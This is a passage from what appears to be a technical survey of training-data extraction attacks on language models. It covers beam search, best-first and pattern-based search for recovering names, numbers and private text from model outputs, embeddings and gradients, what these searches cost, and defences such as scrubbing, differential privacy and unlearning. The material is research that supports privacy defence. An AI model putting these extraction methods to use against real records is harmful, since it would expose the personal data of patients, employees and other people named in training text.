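In later layers the clusters overlap, and the right token is often missing from the list of five. With one recorded vector per token, the list contained the right token 88% of the time at layer 2, 57% at layer 10, 40% at layer 20 and 18% at layer 30. Doubling the list to ten raised the layer 30 rate only to 21%. These rates cover all tokens, and the lists are probably worse for the gaps that reach the beam search, since the earlier stages couldn't identify those tokens with confidence.

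Poor lists can also produce repeated text. In one test on the last layer's output, the program recovered little more than a question's first word and question mark, and filled most of the gaps with "T" and "riter". The beam search can fill each gap only from that gap's list, so the same few wrong tokens must have been on many lists.

Luo, Yu and Xiao count a prompt as plausibly reconstructed if more than 40% of its tokens are right, because its main ideas are then recognisable. That threshold is low for private details, since a prompt can meet it with the patient's name missing. The public model may well rank a rare surname below a common word on the list.

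### Putting a recovered list of words in order

An older attack starts from a list of words that leaks during training. In federated learning, several organisations train a shared model without pooling their records. Each one uses its own text to calculate how the model's weights should change and sends only the result, called a gradient, to a central server. *Recovering Private Text in Federated Learning of Language Models* (Gupta, Gao and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the attacker can intercept one participant's gradients and knows the model's current weights.

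The gradients reveal which tokens the text contained. The model stores a row of numbers for every token in its vocabulary, and in these tests only the rows for tokens in the current batch of text had non-zero gradients. When no defence was used, Gupta and colleagues recovered every token in the batch and no others. But this list of tokens doesn't show how often each one occurs, the order of the tokens or which sentence each belongs to.

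A beam search then builds a sentence from the list, usually starting with a capitalised word. It scores a hypothesis $x$ by

$$\log P(x) - \rho R(x)$$

where $R(x)$ counts repeated runs of tokens and $\rho$ sets the size of the penalty. The probability comes from the shared model, which may already have memorised some of the text.

The penalty is necessary because the search can use any listed word any number of times and tends to repeat itself. Before the model had trained on one sentence about a stingray that feeds by day and night, the search's output included "at night during night day during day". Penalising repeated pairs of tokens worked almost as well as knowing how often each word occurred. But it can also penalise correct text, such as a sentence that mentions "Tom Vane" twice.

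The beam search may find the right words but put them in the wrong order. For example, "Ada rang Tom" and "Tom rang Ada" contain the same words. After the search, the program rearranges phrases and swaps, deletes or inserts single tokens. It selects versions with a low perplexity and a small gradient, because sentences the model has trained on usually have lower values of both than slightly altered copies.

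Gupta and colleagues tested the attack on the smallest GPT-2 model with Wikipedia text and Enron e-mails. They measured similarity with ROUGE-L, which depends on the longest sequence of words that two sentences share in the same order and runs from 0 to 1. They also counted how many of a sentence's named items, such as people, places and dates, the attack recovered exactly. The averages over 20 batches were:

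| Sentences in the batch | Similarity, Wikipedia | Named items, Wikipedia | Similarity, Enron | Named items, Enron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 28% | 0.61 | 34% |
| 16 | 0.27 | 26% | 0.31 | 40% |
| 128 | 0.29 | 28% | 0.29 | 38% |

The paper describes recovery from a batch of one sentence as nearly perfect, but only its best results fit that description. Similarity falls by about half in larger batches, where the word list mixes words from many sentences. The share of named items hardly changes, perhaps because a larger batch gives the search more sentences to match.

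Some of this success comes from the model's general knowledge of English. With one Wikipedia sentence per batch, the average similarity was 0.41 before the model had trained on any of the private text and 0.53 afterwards.

The recovered sentences can be fluent but factually wrong. One original described a storm near a Mexican port on 22 August, and the version recovered from a batch of 16 gave the date as 22 September and left out the port.

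An attacker can repeat the search, penalising text it has already produced, to find other sentences in the batch. After 100 repetitions on batches of 16, the attack had partly recovered 34% of the sentences, counting any with a similarity above 0.25. But only 7% of the generated sentences passed this threshold, and Gupta and colleagues leave open how an attacker would pick them out.

### How much each constraint leaves to the beam

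These attacks start from very different kinds of access, so their success rates can't be ranked against each other.

| Attack | What the attacker has | Constraint | What the beam scores | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | the model and the masked conversation | preference for the right type of span | probability under the attacked model, averaged over all mentions, and the type score | 18.989% of items with several guesses |
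| Luo, Yu and Xiao | vectors from the middle of the model | five tokens per gap | probability of each missing token under a public model | 20% to 99% of tokens, depending on the layer |
| Gupta and colleagues | gradients and the current model | only words in the batch | probability under the shared model, minus a penalty for repeats | 26% to 40% of named items on average |

Suppose three tokens in a row are missing. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 33 trillion combinations. A type score changes their ranking but rules out almost none of them. A list of 20 words reduces the number to 8,000, and five candidates per token reduce it to 125, which an attacker could score in full without a beam search.

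A tighter constraint means that more of the private text has leaked before the beam search begins. In Luo, Yu and Xiao's attack on early layers, almost the whole prompt is known by then. Gupta and colleagues ran their search with and without the word list and recovered considerably more named items with it, even from large batches. In the Mitsubishi Electric attack, the beam search has to find the item itself and depends on what the model has memorised.

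A tight constraint is useful only if it allows the right tokens. Gupta and colleagues' list was complete, so a wrong result meant the search had chosen or ordered the words badly. If the right token is missing from a list of five, neither a wider beam nor a better language model can recover it. The type score avoids this limit but does little for rare names. Wang and colleagues choose the first token by probability alone and add the type score from the second token on, so the search may drop a rare name before the score applies.

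### Beam search compared with sampling

Sampling can still find a name that beam search drops early. Suppose 20 common first names each have a probability of 0.02, and each can be followed by ten equally likely surnames. Each of these full names then has a probability of 0.002. A rarer first name has a probability of 0.005, but its surname is certain, so the full name also has a probability of 0.005. This is the most probable full name, yet a beam of width 20 discards it at the first step, however often the attacker runs the search. A set of 64 random samples has a 27% chance of including it.

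Beam search has the advantage over sampling when a name starts with a likely token. Sampling may draw the same few names repeatedly, while beam search keeps a different hypothesis in each place in the beam.

Yu, Pang and colleagues (2023) compared greedy decoding with beam search in *Bag of Tricks for Training Data Extraction from Language Models*. They gave the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model the first 50 tokens of 1,000 training passages and checked whether it reproduced the next 50 exactly. Each passage occurred only once in the training data. Greedy decoding reproduced 37.0% of the continuations, and a beam of width 2 reproduced 50.6%. Widening the beam to 5 raised this only to 51.3%.

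Nucleus sampling, the best sampling method, came close to beam search. It draws only from the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, and at its best setting it raised the success rate by 31% over the baseline. Moving from greedy decoding to a beam of width 2 gave a relative gain of 37%. The two gains may not start from the same baseline, and Yu and colleagues ran each beam width only once, so the difference is too small to show that beam search is better. They then studied mainly sampling, because it produces more varied candidates.

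Beam search also suits a memorised passage of 50 tokens better than a missing name. After a 50-token prefix, the model may give one token a fairly high probability from the first step, whereas many first names can follow "On 4 May".

The evidence on personal details favours beam search more clearly. When Furukawa and Oprea looked for patients' cities, a wide beam succeeded nearly twice as often as top-k sampling. Their COVA attack, which keeps candidates longer, did even better. This suggests that ordinary beam search probably discarded some of the correct cities too early.

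## What the search costs

A wider beam or a larger sample can recover more of the missing names, but it takes more forward passes. Scoring every possible span would always find the most probable one, but for names this is far beyond any computer, so practical attacks may miss it.

### How many spans could fill a blank

GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and names in the court cases that Lukas and colleagues used are four tokens long on average. The number of possible spans of four tokens is

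$$50{,}257^4 \approx 6.4 \times 10^{18}$$

Nearly all of these are nonsense, but a program without a complete list of names can't tell in advance which ones to skip.

The attacker doesn't know the length of the name either. Including every span of one, two or three tokens adds only 0.002% to the count. Allowing for longer names increases the count far more, because each extra token multiplies it by 50,257. There are about 4 × 10³⁷ spans of eight tokens.

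The amount of computation depends on how much text is missing and has little to do with the number of constraints. If the required phrases are known, the search only has to find places for them, and Post and Vilar's dynamic beam allocation keeps the same number of hypotheses however many phrases there are. A blank is a single constraint, but its content is unknown. If the attacker already knew the missing name, one forward pass would score the whole sentence. Two missing names of four tokens each have as many possible token combinations as one missing span of eight tokens.

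*The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) estimated that scoring all 10¹⁶ possible credit card numbers would take one ordinary GPU 4,100 years. That is about 77,000 numbers per second. At the same speed, scoring the four-token spans would take 2.6 million years, and GPT-2 would be much slower, since the paper's main test model had only about 600,000 parameters. Shorter secrets with a fixed format are practical to search exhaustively. Scoring all one billion nine-digit numbers at 77,000 per second would take less than four hours.

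### Proofs for an older kind of model

Lukas and colleagues call the search intractable because an attacker who knows nothing about the name, not even its length, would have to try every valid span. They give a practical argument rather than a proof, and it is slightly too strong, because a program can skip many spans by abandoning improbable openings, as Stahlberg and Byrne did with translations.

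*Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (Chen, Gilroy and colleagues, 2017) gives proofs for a closely related problem, which is how hard it is to find the most probable text under a recurrent neural network (RNN). An RNN is an older kind of language model that reads a text token by token and updates a fixed-size list of numbers at each token. Finding this text is like filling a blank with no prefix and nothing after it except the end of the text.

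For RNNs in general, the problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve it for every RNN. The proof, which *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) also presents, builds an RNN that simulates an arbitrary computer program while it generates text. If the program never halts, every text has a probability below 0.12. If it halts after $T$ steps, the text of length $3T-5$ has a probability of at least 0.25. An algorithm that could always determine whether some text has a probability above 0.12 could therefore determine whether any given program halts, which no algorithm can do.

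This RNN is unusual because it may assign some probability to texts that never end. If the probabilities of all finite texts add up to 1, the problem becomes solvable. To check whether any text has a probability above some threshold $c$, a program can go through all finite texts one by one and add up their probabilities. It stops when it finds a text above $c$, or when the remaining probability is less than $c$. But this can take extremely long, because no computable function of the RNN's size limits the length of the most probable text.

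Chen and colleagues also consider texts whose length is limited to a polynomial in the size of the RNN. The problem is then NP-complete. Checking a proposed text is quick, but nobody knows an efficient method that finds the best text in every case, and most computer scientists believe there isn't one. Under the same assumption, no efficient method can guarantee a result as close to the best as one likes. Chen and colleagues see this as some justification for using greedy and beam search.

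These results don't establish how hard it is to recover a name. They cover single-layer RNNs with a particular activation function, while GPT-2 and Llama are transformers. Chen and colleagues only suggest that more complex RNNs behave the same way. The proofs also address the worst case, using specially constructed networks, and a trained model may be much easier to search.

Limiting spans to eight tokens also makes their number finite for a given vocabulary, so a program could in principle try them all. In practice, an attacker can't, because there are 4 × 10³⁷ of them.

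Simpler language models don't have this problem. If each word's probability depended only on the word before it, any continuation would be as likely after "Tom Vane" as after "Ada Vane". The search could drop the less probable name, and an ordinary shortest-path algorithm would quickly find the best text. In a neural model, the first name still affects whether "his wrist" or "her wrist" is likely later. Post and Vilar note that each hypothesis therefore represents its complete history, so the search can't merge two of them.

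### Extending the most probable text first

Carlini and colleagues developed an exact search that usually avoids most of the work. It adapts Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest route through a network:

1. The program puts the prefix into a queue.
2. It takes the most probable text out of the queue.
3. If that text is complete, the program returns it and stops.
4. Otherwise, it runs the model on the text and adds every permitted extension to the queue.
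5. It goes back to step 2.

In the first section's example, the first names Ada, Tom and Iris had probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The program extends "Ada" first and gets "Ada Reed" at 0.20. "Tom" is now the most probable text in the queue, and extending it gives "Tom Vane" at 0.24. This name is complete and more probable than anything else in the queue, so the program stops. It doesn't need to look up surnames for "Iris", because no name starting with "Iris" can have a probability above 0.20.

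With the other set of probabilities, 0.39, 0.31 and 0.30, a beam of width 2 lost the best name, "Iris Cole". The queue discards nothing, so "Iris" is still in it at 0.30 when "Tom Vane" enters at 0.248. Because "Iris" has the higher probability, the program extends it next and finds "Iris Cole" at 0.27.

The cost depends on how probable the answer is. If the most probable complete span has $L$ tokens and probability $p$, the program only extends partial texts with a probability of at least $p$. The probabilities of all partial texts of the same length add up to at most 1, so there can be no more than $1/p$ of them at each length. This gives

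$$\text{forward passes} \le \frac{L}{p}$$

Finding a nine-digit number with a probability of 0.001 therefore takes at most 9,000 passes, however many other numbers are possible. In the worst case, when all nine-digit numbers are equally probable, the program may have to extend every partial number. That takes about 111 million passes rather than a billion, because each pass gives the probabilities of all ten possible next digits.

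### Measured savings on planted numbers

To test the search, Carlini and colleagues planted a random nine-digit number in a small collection of English text and trained a model that reads one character at a time. They measured memorisation by a number's exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |\mathcal{R}| - \log_2(\text{rank})$$

Here $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of possible secrets, and the rank is the true secret's position when all of them are sorted from most to least probable under the model. *Secrets Everywhere* (2026), which applies the measure to models that predict people's movements, describes it as how much the model reduces uncertainty about the secret. Halving the rank adds 1 to the measure. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) notes that the maximum depends on the candidate set. For a billion numbers it is about 30, and some values in *The Secret Sharer* are slightly higher than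 this because they are estimates.

The search took about 100,000 queries to find a number that the model had completely memorised, though it occurred only once in the training text. Exhaustive scoring would have taken a billion. Elsewhere, Carlini and colleagues report 10,000 queries for numbers with an exposure above 30. The search took longer when the model had memorised the number less well. It always succeeded when the estimated exposure was above 33 and never when it was below 31.

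"The Secret Sharer" describes separate models trained on the e-mails of individual Enron employees. The search recovered three of the ten credit card and social security numbers in these e-mails within a few hours.

In all these tests, the program knew the format of the secret and had at most a few choices for each character. If the secret is a name, any token in the vocabulary could come next, which also makes the queue much larger. Extending 100,000 partial numbers by one digit adds at most a million entries, but extending 100,000 partial names by one token from GPT-2's vocabulary could add five billion.

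### How a suffix weakens the search

The planted number came at the end of its sentence, so there was no suffix. The exact search needs far more computation when there is a suffix, because the probability of the complete sentence includes every token after the blank.

Suppose the right name in the hospital note has a probability of 0.00001 after "On 4 May" and is followed by a suffix of 40 tokens, each with a probability of 0.3. The suffix then has a probability of about 10⁻²¹, and the name and suffix together about 10⁻²⁶. To prove that this is the most probable sentence, the program has to rule out every partial name with a probability above 10⁻²⁶. Even a very strange string of several tokens can be more probable than that.

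The search becomes manageable if the model has memorised the record. If each suffix token has a probability of 0.95, the whole suffix has a probability of 0.13, and the name and suffix together have a probability of 0.0000013. The search then has to check at most about 780,000 partial names of each length. This is still a lot of work for one blank, but someone with the model's weights could do it.

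### Searching for text that fits a pattern

Kuchnik, Smith and Amvrosiadis (2022), in *Validating Large Language Models with ReLM*, generalise this kind of search to many other formats. Users of their system, ReLM, describe the permitted text with a regular expression, a compact notation for a set of strings. For example, one expression can cover every date with a month, a day and a year. ReLM turns the expression into an automaton that reads characters, and converts that into one that reads the model's tokens. It can then search the automaton for the most probable texts or draw random samples from it.

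The conversion is complicated because a word can correspond to several token sequences. GPT-2 can write "The" as one token, as "T" and "he", as "Th" and "e", or as three single letters. A string of $n$ characters can have up to $2^{n-1}$ such splits, so a ten-letter name can have up to 512. The standard split is usually the shortest, but about 3% of the texts that GPT-2 generated without a prompt contained a non-standard split. ReLM can search all the splits or only the standard ones.

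In one test, Kuchnik and colleagues asked for George Washington's date of birth and allowed every possible date. The larger GPT-2 XL ranked a wrong date first, although the right one was among its top ten. If the test had offered only four dates with different years, the model could have picked the right one from the year alone. In inference attacks on names, a short list of candidates can likewise make a model seem to have memorised more than it has.

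ReLM can also apply a top-k rule, which limits the number of branches at each step. With k = 40, there are at most 2.56 million spans of four tokens instead of 6.4 × 10¹⁸. But as with top-k sampling, this rules out any name with a token outside the top 40.

Kuchnik and colleagues tested how quickly ReLM could find web addresses that GPT-2 might have memorised. It found working addresses up to 15 times as fast as the best version of ordinary random sampling. Random samples contained many duplicates and malformed addresses, while ReLM produced each address once and always in a valid format. Adamson and Song (2025), in *Replicating ReLM Results*, repeated the test with a tenth of the samples and found that ReLM was about 10 times as fast as random sampling. They attribute the difference to their smaller sample.

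The factor of 10 or 15 for ReLM and the factor of 10,000 in *The Secret Sharer* are measured against different baselines. Carlini and colleagues compared their search with scoring every possible number, while the ReLM factor is relative to sampling, which already favours probable text. A working web address is also weaker evidence of memorisation than a random number, because a model can generate the address of a well-known site without having memorised it.

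### One blank with a beam and with samples

Beam search and sampling keep computation low by fixing the amount of work in advance. For example, a beam search of width 20 that looks for a name of up to eight tokens in a sentence with a 40-token suffix extends at most 20 partial names at each of at most eight steps.

The search keeps up to 20 extended spans at each of eight steps, or up to 160 in total. Because the name's length is unknown, any of these spans could be the complete name. The program therefore inserts each one into the sentence and scores the suffix after it, which takes up to 160 scoring passes covering up to 6,400 suffix tokens in total.

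The attack of Lukas and colleagues instead scores 64 sampled candidates. If each sampled continuation is eight tokens long, the two methods compare as follows:

| | Beam of width 20 | 64 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens added after the prefix | up to 160 | 512 |
| Spans to score | up to 160 | up to 64 |
| Suffix tokens to score | up to 6,400 | up to 2,560 |

The beam search processes about twice as many tokens in total as sampling. Sampling saves more computation when several samples contain the same name, because the program scores that name only once. Longer continuations take more computation, but they give the program more chances to find a name that doesn't directly follow the prefix.

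Most of the computation in both methods comes from the suffix. A program could reduce it by first discarding spans that are obviously not names, such as the first half of a surname.

Neither beam search nor sampling is certain to find the best name. A wide enough beam is certain to keep the patient's name, but if that name has a probability of 0.00001, the beam must be 100,000 wide, which means scoring up to 32 million suffix tokens. Sampling would need about 300,000 continuations for a 95% chance of including the name.

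The next table compares the methods for a span of up to $L$ tokens. For best-first search, $p$ is the probability of the best complete text, including any suffix. For beam search, $p$ is the probability of the correct span after the prefix.

| Method | Forward passes | What it has to store | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive scoring | one for each possible span | the best span so far | finds the most probable sentence |
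| Best-first search | up to $L/p$, plus any passes to score suffixes | all partial texts still in the queue | finds the most probable sentence |
| ReLM's shortest-path search | as above, but with fewer branches | the queue and the automaton | finds the most probable token sequence that the pattern and the top-k rule allow |
| Beam search | up to width × $L$, plus one for each span scored | the current hypotheses and the spans to score | keeps the right span only if the width is at least $1/p$ |
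| Sampling and ranking | one for each sampled token, plus one for each span scored | the candidate set | none |

### Caching and batching

How much computation the search needs depends on both the number of forward passes and how much text each pass processes, which varies widely. In a left-to-right transformer, the internal results for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the program can cache these results and reuse them when text is added to the end.

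With a cache, the beam search needs to process the prefix only once. If the prefix in the example has 100 tokens, the search processes 6,660 tokens in total, including 160 added tokens and 6,400 suffix tokens. Without a cache, it would process the prefix again for every extension and every score, bringing the total to almost 38,000 tokens. Caching can't reduce the work on the suffix, because the results for each suffix token depend on the name before it.

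The cache for GPT-2 Large takes up about 184 kilobytes of memory per token, since it stores about 92,000 numbers at two bytes each. A beam of width 20 needs less than 50 megabytes for the prefix and all the added tokens if the hypotheses share one copy of the prefix. Best-first search needs more memory because it jumps between distant branches and may return to any of them. A queue of 100,000 partial texts, each with five tokens after the prefix, would need about 92 gigabytes, so the program would have to discard most of the cached results and recompute them when needed.

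Batching saves time without reducing the number of tokens processed. A GPU can run the model on many texts at once, so a beam search can extend its 20 hypotheses together and needs only eight sequential steps. The 64 samples can also be generated in parallel. Once the candidates are known, the program can score all their suffixes in one or a few large batches.

Best-first search is harder to batch because it handles one text at a time. Carlini and colleagues took many texts out of the queue at once, which made the search 50 to 500 times as fast. But the first complete text is then no longer certain to be the most probable one, so their program runs for as many more rounds as it took to find that text, then returns the most probable complete text it has found. This makes a mistake less likely, but to rule one out, the program would have to continue until every text left in the queue was less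 probable than the best complete one.

### How access changes the number of queries

These savings require control over the model. An attacker who uses someone else's interface may need many queries for what would otherwise be a single forward pass.

Lukas and colleagues assume that each query returns probabilities for only the next token, so scoring a 40-token suffix takes 40 queries. The beam search in the example needs up to 6,400 queries for the suffixes, and the 64 samples need up to 2,560. Each query also resends the preceding text, so with a 100-token prefix, the beam search sends almost 800,000 tokens to recover one name. Providers usually charge by the token, and Lukas and colleagues point out that this limits how often an attacker can query the model. An interface that returns the probability of every token in a submitted text would reduce the 6,400 queries to 160.

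Delays also add up, especially for methods that can't send queries in parallel. If each query took half a second, 100,000 queries in a row would take about 14 hours. Carlini and colleagues warn that their times don't include remote querying, so a real attack could take much longer.

If the interface returns only the top 20 tokens, a beam of width 20 can still run without loss. It needs up to 141 queries, one for the prefix and 20 for each of the next seven steps. If the interface returns only the top five tokens, the search misses any name whose first token ranks sixth or lower.

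The suffix is the bigger problem, because it can't be scored if any of its tokens is unlisted. Even if each of the 40 tokens independently had a 90% chance of being listed, all 40 would be listed only 1.5% of the time.

If an interface returns only text, the attacker can't run the beam search or score suffixes, and can only sample and count. To test a name against the suffix, the attacker would have to keep sampling until the model generated exactly those 40 tokens after the name. With a probability of 10⁻²¹, as in the hospital note, this would practically never happen. If the model follows instructions, the recollection method of *R.R.* partly gets around this, but the attacker still can't rank the suggested names by probability.

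## What reduces the leakage

A search recovers a missing name only if the model scores that name above the other candidates and the attacker can see enough of the scores to tell. Some defences change the training so that the name never gets a high score. Others leave the model unchanged and restrict what outsiders can see.

### Scrubbing and differential privacy

Scrubbing finds the PII in the training data and removes or masks it before training. If the scrubber catches every mention of Tom Vane, nothing in the data connects him to the hospital note. Even a perfect search then finds only a name that happens to fit the sentence.

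Lukas and colleagues replaced every item they found with the same mask. Milder forms of scrubbing insert a label such as NAME or give each person a fixed code. Codes keep the text more useful because a reader can still follow who did what. But anyone who works out who a code refers to in one sentence can identify that person in every other sentence where the code appears.

Differential privacy leaves the names in the data and limits how much any one record can change the model. Suppose $D$ and $D'$ are two datasets that differ in one record, and $O$ is any set of models that training might produce. A training method $\mathcal{M}$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if

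$$\Pr(\mathcal{M}(D) \in O) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr(\mathcal{M}(D') \in O) + \delta$$

for every such pair and every such set. The small number $\delta$ allows for rare exceptions. With ε = 1, one extra record can make an outcome at most 2.7 times as probable, apart from $\delta$. With ε = 8, the value Lukas and colleagues used, the factor is almost 3,000. That is a weak promise on paper, so only measurements can show how much protection it gives in practice.

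To get the guarantee, the training program computes a separate gradient for each record, scales down any gradient above a fixed size, and adds random noise. The hospital note can then raise the probability of "Tom Vane" after "On 4 May" only slightly, so sampling is less likely to put his name on the candidate list. The note also does little to make the broken wrist more probable after his name than after another, so his name is less likely to rank first.

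Lukas and colleagues compared the two defences on GPT-2 Large and the court cases:

| Measure | No defence | Differential privacy (ε = 8) | Scrubbing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 18% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Inference among 100 candidates | 70% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| Share of PII found by extraction | 23% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Membership score | 0.96 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.5 |
| Test perplexity | 9 or 14 | 14 | 16 | 16 |

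Differential privacy cut reconstruction from 18.27% to 0.55%, a factor of 33, but cut inference by a factor of only about 8. Reconstruction depends on sampling as well as ranking, so its larger drop suggests that differential privacy disrupts both steps.

Scrubbing reduced inference to the level of a random guess. Under differential privacy, inference still succeeded 8% of the time, which is well above chance, though some of that success may come from general patterns in the court records.

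Differential privacy also removed most of the effect of model size. Without it, extraction found 9% of the PII for the smallest GPT-2 and 23% for the Large model, but with it the share stayed at about 3% for all three sizes tested.

The undefended model has a perplexity of 9 if it can generate names and other PII freely, and 14 if a program masks the PII it generates. The first figure is lower because it includes the model's ability to predict PII. For a developer who would have to mask names anyway, the baseline is 14. Differential privacy does not raise perplexity above that, and scrubbing raises it slightly. For an e-mail assistant that needs to write names, 9 is the fairer baseline, and both defences raise perplexity by more.

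The membership score measures how well an attacker can tell whether a sentence was in the training data, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is always being right. Scrubbing lowers it only to 0.82. Someone who already knows about the hospital note could still often confirm that the developer trained on it, even though the patient's name was removed before training.

### What scrubbers miss

The zeros for scrubbing are too optimistic because Lukas and colleagues used the same automatic tagger to scrub the data and to measure the leak. If the tagger misses a name, it stays in the training data and isn't counted as PII when the model reproduces it. They describe their leakage figures as a lower bound for this reason.

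They cite a recall of 97% for names in clinical text and 80% for care unit numbers, where recall is the share of real items that a tagger finds. Even 97% leaves gaps when a name occurs often. If a tagger has an independent 97% chance of catching each mention, a name with five mentions has a 14% chance of surviving at least once. (Real errors aren't independent, since a tagger that misses an unusual name once will probably miss it again.)

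Furukawa and Oprea tested Presidio, Microsoft's open-source scrubber, on their medical and legal conversations. They had inserted the PII themselves, so they knew what it should mask. Presidio masked every e-mail address and at least 99% of names and telephone numbers, but only 62% of locations, even when items masked under the wrong label were counted. It masked every date that counted as PII, but only 13% of the items it masked as dates were correct. Many of the others were ordinary numbers, such as quantities of medication.

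Scrubbing would remove the e-mail addresses that the attack on patients' home cities searches for, but it would leave many of the cities. Furukawa and Oprea didn't run their attack on the scrubbed models, so how many cities it would still recover is unknown.

Scrubbing the training data raised Qwen2.5 7B's perplexity only from 2.37 to 2.47 on the medical data and from 2.25 to 2.37 on the legal data. But the model also learned to write placeholders. When a task required personal details that the user had supplied, such as editing an e-mail to a doctor, only 64.3% of the medical replies and 84.8% of the legal ones contained no placeholders. The model trained on unscrubbed data left none. Perplexity barely reflects this damage because it averages over all the other words.

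### Facts that occur in many records

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the model, so it may not protect a fact that appears in many records. If twelve colleagues each mention in an e-mail that Ada Reed is in hospital, removing any one e-mail changes the model little, and the model can satisfy the guarantee and still reveal the fact. The guarantee extends to groups of records, but ε grows with the size of the group. If ε is 8 for a single record, it is 96 for all twelve, which is so large that the guarantee rules out almost nothing.

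Lukas and colleagues note that the guarantee protects the person who contributed a record, not the people the record describes. A developer could extend it to whole groups of people who share information, but usually doesn't know who belongs to which group, and assuming the worst case would badly degrade the model's performance.

Their results fit this account. Items that occurred only once sometimes leaked from the undefended models but never from those with differential privacy. The protected models also never produced a real telephone number from the Enron e-mails. They did produce some e-mail addresses of similar length, probably because an address usually resembles its owner's name.

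Deduplication, which removes repeated text before training, looks like the natural complement. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, lists it among the defences against extraction. The case for it rests mostly on evidence that leakage rises with repetition. In the fine-tuned GPT-2 models, an item that occurred twice as often leaked about twice as often. Earlier work on whole passages in models trained from scratch found a steeper rise.

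But Lukas and colleagues counted how often each piece of PII occurred and didn't test deduplication. Removing copied records would help with an e-mail that twenty people forwarded, but not with the name repeated by the twelve colleagues, who each wrote a different message. Removing those repeats would be scrubbing, because a program would have to recognise the name.

Deduplication also may not help much when there are few repeats to begin with. Furukawa and Oprea found no consistent relationship between repetition and recovery in their data, where counts stayed below ten. They suggest several reasons why this differs from the GPT-2 results, which covered counts up to about 100. One is that their attack has to connect a detail to the right person, so producing the detail more often isn't enough.

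Recency, like repetition, makes text easier to recover. The survey *Identifying and Mitigating Privacy Risks Stemming from Language Models* (Smith, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2023) reports that large models are least likely to forget the examples they saw most recently. A private fine-tuning set comes last in training, so it is exposed even if every record in it is unique.

Lukas and colleagues suggest training with differential privacy and scrubbing only what it fails to protect, such as names that occur many times. This would leave more of the text intact, but they didn't test it.

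### Private training from the start

In the GPT-2 experiments, differential privacy covered only the fine-tuning, so text the public model had memorised earlier could still leak. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a version of Google's Gemma model trained with differential privacy throughout. It was then the largest such model with openly available weights. Tests for exact and approximate copies of training text detected no memorisation.

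That is good evidence against extraction of whole passages, but weaker evidence against inference from a list of candidates. Inference is a more sensitive test, and GPT-2 Large still leaked some names under it despite differential privacy. *VaultGemma* also reports that its model is less useful than models trained without differential privacy, and gives formulas for predicting how this gap depends on the computation and privacy level a developer chooses.

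*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) compares differential privacy with methods that target only personally identifiable information (PII). One of these targeted methods trains the model on pairs of texts that are identical except that the PII is masked in one of them, and teaches it to prefer the masked version.

A search might still recover names after this kind of training, because it compares names with one another and not with a mask. If the training lowers the probability of every name by the same factor, sampling will produce fewer names, but an attacker who inserts candidates into the blank will get the same ranking.

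Preference training that comes before the private data offers little protection. Furukawa and Oprea took a version of Qwen2.5 7B that its developers had already trained to follow instructions, fine-tuned it on the medical conversations, and repeated their attack. Given only a person's name, the attack found 11.4% of e-mail addresses within 25 answers, compared with 3.1% before the fine-tuning.

### Unlearning and editing

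If a developer discovers a leak after training, retraining the model from scratch without the leaked record is usually too expensive. Unlearning is further training meant to achieve the same result. *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (2026) explains that most unlearning methods raise the model's loss on the text to be forgotten while preserving its performance on other text. In a constrained beam search, this lowers the score of the correct name.

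How far the secret's score has to fall depends on how the attacker searches. *Leak@k* (2025) notes that most evaluations of unlearning use greedy decoding, which shows only whether the model still produces the secret when it picks the most likely token at each step. It argues that tests should measure how the risk grows as an attacker draws more samples. In one of its examples, the first digit of a person's age has become less likely, but once sampling produces that digit, the rest becomes much more likely.

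Suppose unlearning lowers the probability of "Tom" in the hospital note from 0.6 to 0.02, while "Vane" still follows "Tom" with a probability of 0.95. Greedy decoding now picks another name, so the test counts the record as forgotten. But the full name still has a probability of 0.019. Someone who draws 200 samples has a 98% chance of seeing it, and a beam of width 60 is certain to keep it.

An earlier proposal is to make the model's output more predictable, so that unlikely tokens rarely appear. *Leak@k* objects that this also removes the variety that users want. Ensuring that the sensitive tokens never appear while leaving the rest of the distribution unchanged would be better, but it is harder.

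Unlearning also assumes access to the original training data, but a company that fine-tunes a downloaded model usually lacks that access and may not know which records to remove. *Data-Free Privacy-Preserving for LLMs via Model Inversion and Selective Unlearning* (2026) tries to avoid this requirement by reconstructing likely training text from the model itself, filling it with invented PII, and then unlearning at the level of single tokens. The paper reports a balance of privacy and usefulness close to that of unlearning with the real data.

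Other methods look for the parts of the network that produce the PII and alter them. *PATCH* (2025) edits circuits, which are groups of connected components, and also tries this on a model that already has differential privacy. *Prune the Leaky Neurons* (2026) removes individual neurons, which it finds by comparing the model with a reference model that has seen the same records without the PII. A developer has to identify the PII to build that reference, so a name that the tagger misses could escape this defence too.

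### Limits on the interface

A provider can also leave the model unchanged and withhold the probabilities that a search needs to rank candidates.

An early test of a restricted interface used Smart Reply, a feature that suggests short answers to a message. Jayaraman, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Combing for Credentials*, fine-tuned GPT-2 for this task and hid 100 invented logins in the training data, ten copies of each. The attacker saw only the suggested replies. The service added its own end-of-message marker after the attacker's message, so the attacker couldn't supply the opening words of the reply.

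With simple queries, the attacker recovered about 1 e-mail address under this restriction, compared with about 15 without it. But Smart Reply learns from its users' messages, so Jayaraman and colleagues also let the attacker contribute some training messages that made the model more likely to leak. With 20 queries, this attacker recovered 17 of the 100 logins through the restricted service, compared with 31 through direct access to the model.

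The interface roughly halved the leakage, far less protection than the first test had suggested. Stopping training after two passes over the data instead of ten reduced the number of leaked logins from 17 to about 1, but passwords on their own still leaked at a rate of 22 in 100. Differential privacy with ε = 1, a much stricter setting than Lukas and colleagues used, reduced all of these leaks to zero.

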